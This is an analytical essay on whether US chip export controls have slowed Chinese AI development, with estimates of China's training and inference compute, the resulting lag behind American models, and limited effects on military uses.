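DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, became the best-known evidence that export controls had failed. DeepSeek reported that the V3 training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips. SemiAnalysis found that V3 had a composite benchmark score of 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. Epoch AI's data suggest that the May 2025 version of R1 took about a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, yet scored far higher than GPT-4.

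These results showed that a skilled team could get close to the frontier with modest compute, and that a lead of a few months in methods is hard to protect. But they provided little evidence about whether a strict chip ban would work, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023.

The reported hours also cover only the final run, and a developer has to pay for experiments, failed attempts and staff as well. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies understate their compute, so it adds 50% to DeepSeek's figure, although it offers no direct evidence of under-reporting.

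DeepSeek's efficiency did not remove the advantage of having more chips, since American companies could use its published methods too. R1 was 130 days behind the best American model by Raschka's measure, and nearly two years later the best Chinese model was still two to three months behind.

The more recent question is whether developers can train frontier models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips matched the Ascend 910C, the cluster would amount to about 40,000 H100 equivalents and would take roughly a year to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. That would be a major achievement for Chinese hardware, but it would not close the gap in compute.

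### Running models for millions of users

A lag of a few months tells us little about how much AI a country can use. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 an hour, so one H100e can run about 4.4 such agents. Suppose China and the United States have equally good models, devote half their compute to inference and keep those chips busy 55% of the time:

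| | China, with rented chips | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100e) | 2.8 million | 14.4 million |
| Compute busy with inference (H100e) | 770,000 | 4 million |
| Agents running at once | 3.4 million | 18 million |
| Tokens per day | 15 trillion | 76 trillion |

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could run only about a twentieth as many agents per person. This comparison somewhat overstates the American advantage, because American companies serve customers worldwide.

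Measuring capacity in H100e also understates China's total because it ignores memory bandwidth. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but they have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s. Counting the H20s by bandwidth raises China's total to about 4.4 million and reduces the American advantage from fivefold to a little over threefold. The H20 sales therefore increased China's inference capacity much more than its training capacity.

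There is some evidence that Chinese companies ration their computing power. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese companies have adapted by processing users' requests in large batches, which produces more text per chip but makes each user wait longer. Western hardware generated most of the text from DeepSeek's models in 2025, since anyone could download the weights.

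Rationing within companies may matter more. Inference and research compete for the same chips, so growing demand for Chinese models can slow the development of the next ones. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. If Chinese inference demand grew fivefold in a year, as worldwide token use has, meeting it would take about 2.2 million H100 equivalents by ChinaTalk's method, more than all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025.

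### How much of the gap the controls caused

Chinese developers have often named chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes similar caution across the industry, and Understanding AI reached the same view after visiting several Chinese AI companies. These statements are useful but not neutral, because developers stand to gain if the restrictions are lifted and can blame them for their own failures.

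The main rival explanation is that American companies spend more. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, had promised about $53 billion over three years. 佘 also says Chinese developers are at a disadvantage in money as well as compute. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment.

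Chinese companies would buy many more chips if they could. Smuggled chips have cost up to twice the manufacturer's price in China, and H200 servers tripled in price in a year. Chips would not sell at a premium if the companies merely lacked money or interest. The US controls are not responsible for all of the shortage, however, because Beijing's import restrictions have contributed to it since August 2025.

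Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much compute China would have had without the controls. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong provided about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal years ending in January 2024 and January 2025. The shares by billing address were lower, at 17% and 13%, but they leave out chips that Chinese companies bought through offices abroad. If China had obtained 20% of the world's AI compute, it would have had about 4 million H100e. It had about 1.8 million at home, or 2.8 million including rentals, so the controls may have reduced its compute by 30% to 55%.

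If China's extra share had come entirely from the United States, the American share would have been 62% and *R* about 3 instead of 8. The formula then gives these lags:

| | *R* = 8 | *R* = 3.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth only | 15.5 months | 8.4 months | 7 months |
| Compute growth and shared methods | 7.8 months | 4.2 months | 3.6 months |

The second row fits the observed lags better. It suggests that the controls have put Chinese developers about three or four months further behind, and that without the controls they would still have trailed by a similar amount because American companies buy more chips. The effect of the controls could be larger, since they already limited Chinese purchases in the years used for the 20% figure. It could be smaller if talent, data or management limited Chinese developers more than compute did.

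The effect should grow if China has to rely on its own chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's total compute output is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If *R* were 25, the lag would be one year under the same assumptions about methods. So far, Chinese chips, smuggling, compute rented abroad and older imports have kept *R* well below 25.

Recent releases are consistent with this but do not prove it. From late July to late October 2026, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, according to 佘, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed much of the resulting gap. The pause in Chinese flagship releases could reflect a shortage of compute, better protection against distillation or ordinary variation in release dates.

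### Military uses

BIS originally justified the controls on military grounds, but there is very little public evidence of their military effect. ChinaTalk guesses that government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems together use about 45,000 H100e for inference, and says it is less confident in this figure than in any of its others. That is under 2% of its estimate of China's total, and the government can give the armed forces priority over chatbots, so they could probably get the chips they need even in a severe national shortage.

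Many military uses need little compute. A drone can recognise targets with a small model on a cheap chip, and a single server can run a capable language model for a staff office. C4ADS found that Chinese research institutes, many with defence ties, bought restricted chips a few at a time. Controls on this scale cannot reliably stop purchases that small.

Hacking can also be cheap. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. At late November's rental price, $1,000 would pay for about 140 hours on a B300, or less than a day on an eight-chip server. A chip shortage could only delay the arrival of models capable of such attacks, not prevent the attacks themselves.

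The controls should have more effect on work that needs a great deal of compute. Tracking individuals in real time across China's estimated 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras could require large data centres, as would running millions of AI agents to search for software flaws or analyse intercepted messages. The controls may limit how widely the Chinese state can use AI in these ways, but there is almost no public information about military AI, so outside researchers cannot yet measure the effect.
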